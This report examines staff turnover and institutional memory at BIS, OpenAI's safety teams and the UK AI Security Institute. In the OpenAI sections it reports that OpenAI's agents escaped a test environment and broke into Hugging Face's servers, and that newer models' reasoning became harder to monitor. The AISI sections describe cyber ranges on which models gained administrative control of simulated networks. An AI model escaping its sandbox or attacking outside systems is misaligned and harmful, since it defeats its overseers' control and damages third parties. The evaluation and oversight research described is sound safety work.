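The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access two days later. Lutnick was still secretary, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The stated aim was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on shipments.

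The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 570 chips at the performance limit in the H200 rule.
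- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned customers.
- Most of the Diffusion rule is formally gone, 22 months after it took effect. This includes its control on model weights.

The case-by-case policy for the H200 appears to remain, as does the presumption of denial for more powerful chips going to China.

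### Who left the bureau

Turnover at BIS was heaviest below the two leaders. According to GAO, the bureau grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. TTNews reports that its headcount fell by 101, or 19%, between 2024 and April 2026.

That percentage probably understates the loss of experience. In Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and handles licences, 10 of the 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, and some had three holders. At least 13 senior officials left. Nine of them had been at BIS for a decade or more. They included the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Export Compliance Daily (2025) names Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on export regulations, among the early departures. An office that worked on controls with allied governments was empty by April 2026.

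The average licence application took 38 days in 2023 and 62 in 2025, according to Warren's letter. Staff losses are a plausible cause of the slowdown, but the government also shut down for 43 days, and officials paused licensing early in 2025. Kessler also insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. One person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

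BIS also stopped adding companies to its export blacklist in October 2025, beginning the longest gap since 2008. Warren cites a Reuters report that officials kept more than 100 firms off the list after they had been identified as security risks. Having fewer experts would make it harder to investigate companies, but these firms had already been investigated, and more senior officials decided not to act.

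The departures do not explain the main reversals either. Trump, Lutnick and Kessler made most of those decisions, and there is no sign that they forgot why the earlier rule existed. Lost expertise might help explain why BIS failed to finish a replacement for the Diffusion rule, since several of the people who knew how to draft such rules had left. BIS has not explained why it withdrew its attempted replacement.

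### How long each rule lasted

| Measure | Began | Ended | Time in force | Leaders changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | Enforcement abandoned 13 May 2025 | 120 days, all before the main compliance date | Yes |
| Restriction on the H20 | 9 April 2025 | July 2025 | About 14 weeks | No |
| Rule on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries | Autumn 2025 | Suspended November 2025 | About six weeks | No |
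| Case-by-case review of the H200 | 15 January 2026 | Apparently still in force | Nearly 11 months by early December 2026 | No |
| Controls on Anthropic's models | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days | No |
| Remote-access rule | 19 November 2026 | Still in force | About two weeks by early December 2026 | Not applicable |

Smugglers can adapt to a new rule faster than honest buyers can. They can set up a shell company within weeks, so even a rule that lasts three months gives them time to respond. An honest buyer planning a large data centre typically needs a year or two to find a site, secure electricity and install the chips, which is much longer than any of the measures that ended had lasted.

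Chinese chipmakers need even longer, because building a chip plant usually takes several years and learning to produce advanced chips reliably takes more. They therefore have to plan around the supply they expect in several years, and today's rule is a poor guide to that supply. A reversal that allows more American chips into China may still encourage them to invest, because it shows that Washington could change the rules again. The United States could then strengthen its competitors without keeping many chips out of China.

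### Whether frequent revision helps

The White House defends its approach to export control as "nimble", and AI does change quickly enough to make fixed rules a problem. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to the summer of 2026, so a cap on chip numbers set in early 2025 might soon have needed revision. Renting chips abroad also became easier, which would have steadily weakened a rule that covered only shipments. On this view, even the brief controls on Anthropic can count as a success, because the company made commitments and the government lifted a disruptive restriction as soon as it was satisfied.

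The remote-access rule addressed a new way of obtaining computing power, but the reversal on the H20 and the suspension of the subsidiaries rule came out of trade negotiations. A government may reasonably decide that it needs magnets more than a restriction on chips, but it doesn't learn from that decision whether the restriction was working. The H20 restrictions lasted three months, which was too short to show whether Chinese developers would train weaker models without the chip.

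Some chip policy has taken effect even with the churn. The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since October 2022, under two presidents. Morrison Foerster describes a clear long-term tightening despite many "fits and starts". Developers and chipmakers have had four years to respond to that broad policy, far longer than they had under most measures since January 2025.

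The remote-access rule could also change before it has much effect. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

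## OpenAI's safety teams

Government testers get access to frontier models mainly through agreements with a few companies, which also employ most of the people with practical experience of making such models safe. Since 2023, OpenAI has had four teams working on the risks of much more capable AI. It dissolved three of them between May 2024 and early 2026, and in August 2026 it denied a report that it had disbanded the fourth. Two of the teams were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

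| Team | Task | Leaders | Lifespan | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 reassigned within OpenAI |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on preparing the company and society for AGI | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven moved to other teams |
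| Preparedness | Assess and contain catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Aleksander Madry at first; Dylan Scandinaro from February 2026 | From October 2023; OpenAI denies that it has ended | Subject leads report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety |

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The usual training methods depend on people judging a model's answers, so they would stop working if models became much smarter than their judges. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, started Superalignment to solve this problem. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then use large amounts of computing power to expand its work (OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

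The team first needed reasons to trust such a researcher. It planned to use AI systems to help people check other AI systems (scalable oversight) and to study whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. It also planned to search models automatically for bad behaviour and its internal causes. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether it could detect them with its methods.

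In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave mid-2027 as the target date for the Superalignment team's four-year effort. OpenAI pledged to support the effort with 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that. The team had to compete for an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more.

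One of those people said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have closed the team in its first year without having fallen behind on its pledge. The pledge set a four-year total but no yearly amounts, so the team had little basis for objecting when managers turned down its requests.

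Five of the sources said access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and soon had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean the team lacked computing power even while Sutskever was there.

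Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the Superalignment team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, described this as folding the team into broader research. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, which put much more weight on testing models under development than on working out how to control future ones. OpenAI therefore changed its priorities in the same week that it lost the leaders of the older programme. Keeping the 25 people could preserve their skills, but the company's leaders no longer wanted to carry out the four-year plan in its original form.

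### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

AGI Readiness worked on policy rather than training methods. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes its job as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. Brundage, who had been at OpenAI for six years, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and neither was the rest of the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

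Brundage's farewell message, which the newsletter Obsolete published, describes the handover. The economists moved to a group under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff moved to other teams. Brundage was working with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building. Most of Brundage's colleagues would lose contact with him on the company's messaging system two days later, on Friday, although he offered to keep talking to them. The handover was short, but Brundage took part in it and named the people who would receive the work.

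Much of what Brundage produced was advice for executives and the board. He wrote that he had already told them a good deal about what OpenAI needed to do. Such advice is easy to lose, since a new executive may never learn of it. Publishing more would have helped, but Brundage felt the company's restrictions on publishing had become too tight. He accepted the need for some restrictions.

Mission Alignment was a smaller team with a broader purpose. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission, a different task from working out how to control superintelligent systems. Gizmodo and The Next Web describe it as Superalignment's successor, probably because of its name, but it was closer to a successor to AGI Readiness, at least for the projects that Brundage handed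 over.

OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment after about 16 months and transferred its seven employees. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company in July 2026. Any project that had moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment needed a third team within a year and a half. With each move, people could drop the project or forget why it had started, even if everyone who worked on it stayed at OpenAI.

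### Preparedness and the merger of safety with research

Preparedness had a more immediate job than Superalignment. It had to find out whether OpenAI's current and upcoming models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It also maintained the company's safety framework, and OpenAI published a second version of it in 2025.

The team's leaders changed often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry out of his safety role and gave his duties to another team, which Obsolete regarded as a demotion of the work. Obsolete later reported that OpenAI's top official for catastrophic risk had stepped down in 2025. Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and ran the team for about five months.

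OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined the company in 2021 and run its safety systems group since 2024, left at the time of the merger. Mia Glaese became vice president of both teams, and Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second such merger in less than two years.

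Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that safety work should influence new models earlier and more directly. He also told Wired that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay a product. Both can be right, because people who join a project earlier may have more influence over how a model is built and less over whether the company releases it. Gizmodo, which joked about how often OpenAI's safety leaders leave, acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to cut safety checks for faster releases.

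OpenAI probably lost less institutional memory from Heidecke's departure than the US government's testing office lost from its changes. Jain took over at once and had already led safety teams at OpenAI, so did not have to learn the organisation from scratch.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Financial Times had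 not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts largely match on who does the work, but they differ on whether several specialists who share a boss but sit in different groups still make up a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to study self-improving AI.

That question is partly about wording, but it also matters in practice. A model that is good at hacking and can also improve itself may be more dangerous than either ability alone would suggest, and specialists who each assess one risk could miss the combination. The Next Web argues that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain could have that view, but it would then depend heavily on one person. An advantage of the arrangement is that specialists who work beside the engineers building a model are likely to hear about problems sooner.

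In early August, only weeks after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed work on its next model when it found that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level the company calls critical. This is encouraging because the safety framework was meant to prompt such decisions, so at least some of the team's procedures still worked. OpenAI did not reveal who made the decision, but so soon after the change, the people involved had presumably learned the procedures under the old arrangement. A similar decision in two or three years, by people who had never worked in Preparedness, would be stronger evidence that the company can do without a separate team.

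### The departures of October 2026

OpenAI lost four more safety specialists in autumn 2026. David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major products, resigned and told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). About the same time, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

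OpenAI gave few details but said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports Balesni's view that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they stood at the time.

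Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but they can see what experience OpenAI gave up. In July 2026 the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. The main findings are on record in METR's detailed public report, but the working relationship is harder to replace. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, so his successor will probably be more cautious with outsiders until OpenAI clarifies its rules.

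### How unusual the turnover was

The best-known figure for safety departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. The loss was about 47%, which the headline gave as "nearly half". Obsolete later reported it as more than half.

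Kokotajlo gave the figure in an interview, without listing names or defining who counted. He had left OpenAI four months earlier and was a critic of the company, although he still had friends working there. The group was so small that two people more or fewer would change the result to about 53% or 40%. It is also unclear whether the 16 included anyone hired during the year.

The estimate is still plausible. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman, and Kokotajlo is an eleventh. Together they would account for most of the 14 departures. In its reply, OpenAI praised its safety record but did not challenge the number.

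Kokotajlo described a steady outflow during 2024. If 14 of 30 people left in the first eight months, and the rest kept leaving at the same proportional rate, the group would have lost about 61% of its members in a year. People change jobs often throughout the AI industry, so this figure needs to be compared with turnover elsewhere in the industry.

Two rough comparisons give much lower rates. Obsolete looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only 5 of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there in October 2024, a loss of roughly 30% a year, though it may have counted some people twice. At xAI, half of the founders had left by February 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026), less than three years after the company began, which is a loss of a little over 20% a year.

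Neither is a proper measure of turnover at a whole company. Several people who wrote those papers left to found Anthropic, so the comparison group already contains departures that may have been about safety. Founders also have unusually large financial stakes, which could keep them at the company longer than ordinary staff. 2024 followed a board crisis, so an annual rate based on those eight months exaggerates what safety teams lose in a normal year. The gap is wide enough that safety staff probably left faster than their colleagues in 2024, but there is no good evidence that they have done so every year since.

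OpenAI has lost many people outside its safety teams. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Next Web. The chief revenue officer announced her departure after eight months in the job. At least seven researchers left for Meta in 2025.

Growth also made experienced staff scarce. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024. Even if nobody had left, 55% of the staff would have been there for less than a year. This helps explain why Robinson could call himself "among the longest-tenured employees" after only three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage. A safety team in such a company has to keep teaching its methods to newcomers, which gets harder each time a veteran leaves.

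### What the leavers gave as their reasons

The reason departing staff gave most often in public was disagreement over priorities. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account. Kokotajlo said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Robinson objected to the company's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards, because this guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable.

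Others had milder or different complaints. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry and no longer had time for research he thought important. He praised OpenAI, which had offered to support his later work. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising revenue would tempt the company to break its own rules, a concern about priorities that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

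Pay explains less of the turnover, at least among the people who spoke out. Brundage planned to work for a non-profit. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement and risked losing a great deal of money. Until May 2024, these agreements allowed OpenAI to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never used the clause and would remove it.

But public statements are a biased sample. Someone who leaves for a higher salary has little reason to write an essay about it, and the exit agreements gave critics a strong reason to stay quiet. Several people who left joined competitors. Leike went to Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) notes. Schulman did too, then left after about six months for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Disagreement over priorities could explain these moves, but so could good offers. OpenAI,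 in turn, hired Scandinaro from Anthropic.

Reorganisation, the third explanation, poorly explains why Leike, Sutskever and Brundage left. Leike and Sutskever had left before OpenAI told the rest of Superalignment that the team was ending. Brundage described leaving as his own decision and announced the break-up of AGI Readiness in the same message. With Mission Alignment, by contrast, the company reorganised first, and Achiam accepted a new title before leaving five months later. Scandinaro also took a new job inside OpenAI after the changes to Preparedness.

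Reorganisation drove out at least one person who had stayed. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon after him, telling colleagues that, with AGI Readiness gone, OpenAI no longer had a place for that kind of work. The researcher had spent almost three and a half years there, working on tests for dangerous abilities and rules for AI agents. A count of departures on the day OpenAI dissolved the team would not have included this resignation.

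### Where the research went

Superalignment's best-known result, published in December 2023, was about weak-to-strong generalisation. The team wanted to know what would happen when people had to supervise a model smarter than themselves. No such model existed, so the team had a small model, in place of the people, supervise a larger one.

The researchers first trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on correct answers. They then had it label new examples, with many mistakes, and trained the much more capable GPT-4 on those labels. To measure the outcome, they compared three scores: that of the weak supervisor (W), that of the strong model trained on the weak labels (S), and that of the same strong model trained on correct answers (C). The share of the gap that the strong model recovered is

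(S − W) / (C − W)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the strong model has recovered two thirds of the gap. Recovering none of it would mean the model had only learned to copy its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors.

GPT-4 did considerably better than its supervisor. When the researchers also reinforced its own confident answers during training, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. The experiment was a promising start on one part of the four-year plan.

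By August 2024 at least five of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Burns, the lead author, joined Leike at Anthropic. In 2025 both were co-authors of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which removed the supervisor altogether. Its method has a model label examples itself, searches for a set of labels that fit together, and trains the model on them. On three kinds of task, including checking answers to maths problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. Like the earlier paper, it doesn't solve the whole problem, because it can only bring out ideas the model already has.

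The field therefore kept this line of research, and two of the people who knew it best continued it at another company. OpenAI had also published the paper and its code, so researchers elsewhere could build on it without hiring anyone. The move may still have delayed the work, since the two researchers had to settle in and learn to work with different models. Nobody can tell how much further they would have got at OpenAI, where they had been short of computing power.

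OpenAI kept some of its expertise in the subject. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The company also recruited specialists, and such hiring can bring in knowledge from a competitor or bring back knowledge that left with a former employee years earlier. Korbak and Balesni led a paper by researchers from several organisations on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and both later joined OpenAI to work on this. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, then led a team at the UK's AI institute, and returned in 2025.

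This exchange works best for knowledge that people can publish or carry in their heads, and badly for what they learn about one company's unreleased models. Before his dismissal, Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. He can take his general skill to another employer, but presumably not the models or the company's confidential data. OpenAI can continue the investigation without him if his colleagues have good notes. Otherwise it may have to repeat some of the work, and researchers elsewhere can't supply what is missing because they never had access.

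Limits on publication make this kind of loss more likely. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on risks, and Brundage left partly because of such limits. If a finding is never published, the company may lose it when the people who understand it leave, and the rest of the field never learns it.

The staff who left OpenAI mostly complained about problems other than lost knowledge. Leike had a plan but lacked the computing power to carry it out, and Brundage had given his advice to the people in charge. Staff who were still at the company gave the internal warnings that executives reportedly dismissed before OpenAI's models began hacking other systems. In each case the company had people who knew about the problem. Longer service would have helped only if it had also given them more influence over budgets and releases. Sutskever's standing may have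 given Superalignment that influence until November 2023.

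## The UK's AI institute under three prime ministers

Britain and the United States each founded an institute for testing frontier models in November 2023. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) has since worked under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Its name, directors and parent department have changed, but its main testing programme has continued. Like its American counterpart, it depends on companies for access to unreleased models and cannot block a release.

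### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into a permanent institute two months later. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how quickly AI was advancing.

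Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute, but renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told Parliament that AI could not deliver the growth that ministers wanted unless Britain dealt with its risks. The new remit left out bias, copyright and freedom of speech, and the fact-checker Full Fact objected, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

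Most of the technical staff could carry on as before. Geoffrey Irving recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that they were already spending most of their time testing for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards when he became chief scientist in April 2024. Research on losing control of AI also still fitted the remit. In a letter about the institute's new role, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

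Burnham made a larger change after becoming prime minister in July 2026. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the institute. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and announced a new AI Taskforce to run overall strategy (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*). In the House of Lords, the independent peer Lionel Tarassenko said that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The Institute for Government, a think tank, complained that DSIT had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation in 2023.

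Several people who knew the institute continued to help oversee AI policy. Kanishka Narayan, whose junior post under Starmer had covered the institute, became AI minister with a seat in cabinet (Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026)). Patrick Vallance, previously a minister in DSIT, became chair of the AI Taskforce (*AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026)). Ollie Ilott, the institute's first director, was appointed to run the taskforce (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)).

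The visible disruption has been minor. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on behalf of a House of Commons committee that the institute took almost two months to answer a meeting request and then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee had made the request in July, the month of the reorganisation, which may explain the delay.

### Directors who left but stayed within reach

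| Post | Holders |
|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, since the taskforce of 2023; still chair in May 2026 |
| Director | Ollie Ilott at first; Adam Beaumont, interim, in May 2026; Henry de Zoete by September 2026, with Nate Burnikell as a second director by November |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung until the end of September 2026 |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving, from April 2024; still in post in mid-2026 |

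The British institute had three directors in about three years, which is not obviously better than the American record. But it had a publicly named interim director, whereas the American institute went fourteen months without a publicly identified head. The British institute also kept the same chair and chief scientist while its directors changed.

The people who gave up senior jobs mostly remained available too. Leung stepped down for personal reasons but became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). That November, de Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser when the government founded the institute, so he probably knew the reasons for many of its early decisions.

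AISI may also be changing its research director. In October 2026 its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* invited expressions of interest in the job, which Chris Summerfield had held in mid-2026. AISI did not say in the advertisement whether he was leaving.

### Money, headcount and pay

AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. At the exchange rate in The Star's article, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the American office's $10 million allocation for 2026. The Star's comparison of that $10 million with £360 million of British funding exaggerates the gap, because £360 million would cover more than five years at the current rate.

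The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 two years later. Even if nobody had left, roughly 70% of the larger group would have joined since May 2024. Its institutional memory therefore depends on a fairly small group of veterans, as OpenAI's does.

No public count of departures from the institute seems to exist. A minister told Parliament in 2024 that 148 employees had left DSIT since its creation (Parallel Parliament), but did not give a separate figure for the institute. The institute could have lost many staff and still grown. Experienced staff who have left include Jasmine Wang, who returned to OpenAI in 2025, and Peter Wallich, a senior adviser on AI risk, who went to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit.

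Pay gives staff a reason to leave. The maximum salary below the senior leaders is £145,000, and many employees turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Unlike soldiers in Vietnam, they have no fixed departure date, so the institute can try to persuade the most useful people to stay.

Wallich described other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Security clearance is slow, and experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings, so some of the institute's knowledge may never reach the officials who need it. Name-blind recruitment, which is meant to prevent bias, can make specialists harder to identify, since in a field this small a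 candidate's name may be the quickest guide to their published work.

The institute has got round some of these rules by piloting "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. This helps it replace people who leave, but doesn't address promotion for existing staff.

The rest of the British civil service has long had a similar problem. *Moving On*, a 2019 Institute for Government report, found that some departments were losing 20% to 25% of their staff each year. It estimated that excessive turnover cost the civil service £36 million to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. Many of these people moved to other government jobs, often because that was the surest way to get a rise. The government kept their general experience but lost their knowledge of a particular subject. The estimate covers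 only direct costs, not the effect on policy. The report also gives no turnover rate for the AI institute, whose specialists are paid differently and get much better offers from industry.

### Three years of hacking tests

The institute's work on hacking is the clearest example of a programme that outlasted changes of leadership. It began with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. By February 2025 staff had concluded that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and did not represent the monitoring that real attackers have to evade. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the alternative of custom-built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

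One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute could work that fast because it had already built the range and had staff who knew how to run it.

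"The Last Ones" was a small, weakly defended network, so the institute built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems without any deliberately planted way in.

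On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The programme made slow progress on one of its original aims. Ghanem wanted ranges with defensive tools in February 2025, but more than a year later AISI still listed the lack of these tools as a weakness of its ranges. Zero Energy finally had automated protection on its computers, although no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A team that had forgotten why it gave up the puzzles might have kept making harder ones.

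### Which results can be compared

Some of the institute's results cover models released since November 2022, a year before the institute existed. On the easier puzzles, AISI allowed every model from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. It averaged scores over ten runs for the older models and five for those from GPT-5 onwards. Halving the number of runs makes a score about 40% noisier but doesn't push it up or down, so the long-term trend on these puzzles is sound.

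The institute's chart for the harder puzzles starts with models from August 2025 and allows 50 million tokens, twenty times as many as the chart for easier ones, so scores on the two charts should not be joined into one line. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% a year later. If the earlier models had the smaller allowance, some of that improvement came from giving models longer to work.

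The most useful comparison within Zero Energy is between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models, because all three attacked the same network. Progress between "The Last Ones" in April and Zero Energy in December is much harder to measure. The second network was clearly harder, so models improved, but the two ranges have no common scale. A mistake in a router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended.

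The institute can also compare its conclusions over time. In 2025 its internal tests put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and by early 2026 it found a smaller gap. It needed its earlier results to make that comparison. But the American office has also tracked several generations of models, despite much less stable leadership, so keeping technical staff and their records may matter more than keeping the same director.

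### No powers, and no AI bill

Institutional memory may not be enough to secure the institute's access to models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office did not directly address the report, but replied that the institute and Anthropic still worked closely together and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

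It is also unclear how much companies reveal when they do cooperate. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that AISI researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. Companies may describe their general methods but keep the details secret.

A law could require companies to cooperate, but successive governments have put one off. Late in 2023 Michelle Donelan, Sunak's technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she did not expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes the promise in Labour's 2024 manifesto of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July set out the new government's legislation and repeated the aim, but did not include an AI bill. In 2025 ministers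 postponed the bill again while Kyle considered a broader one that would also cover copyright.

Parliamentarians repeatedly questioned the UK's reliance on voluntary AI oversight. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and the government began its answer by describing the institute's scientific research (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review, since testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing millions of sexualised images. A minister replied that a number of those cases were already illegal and that the government would keep enforcing the law, but said only that conversations about further policy would continue (Westminster Brief). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee asked whether voluntary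 commitments were still enough (UK Parliament). Britain still had no AI bill in early December.

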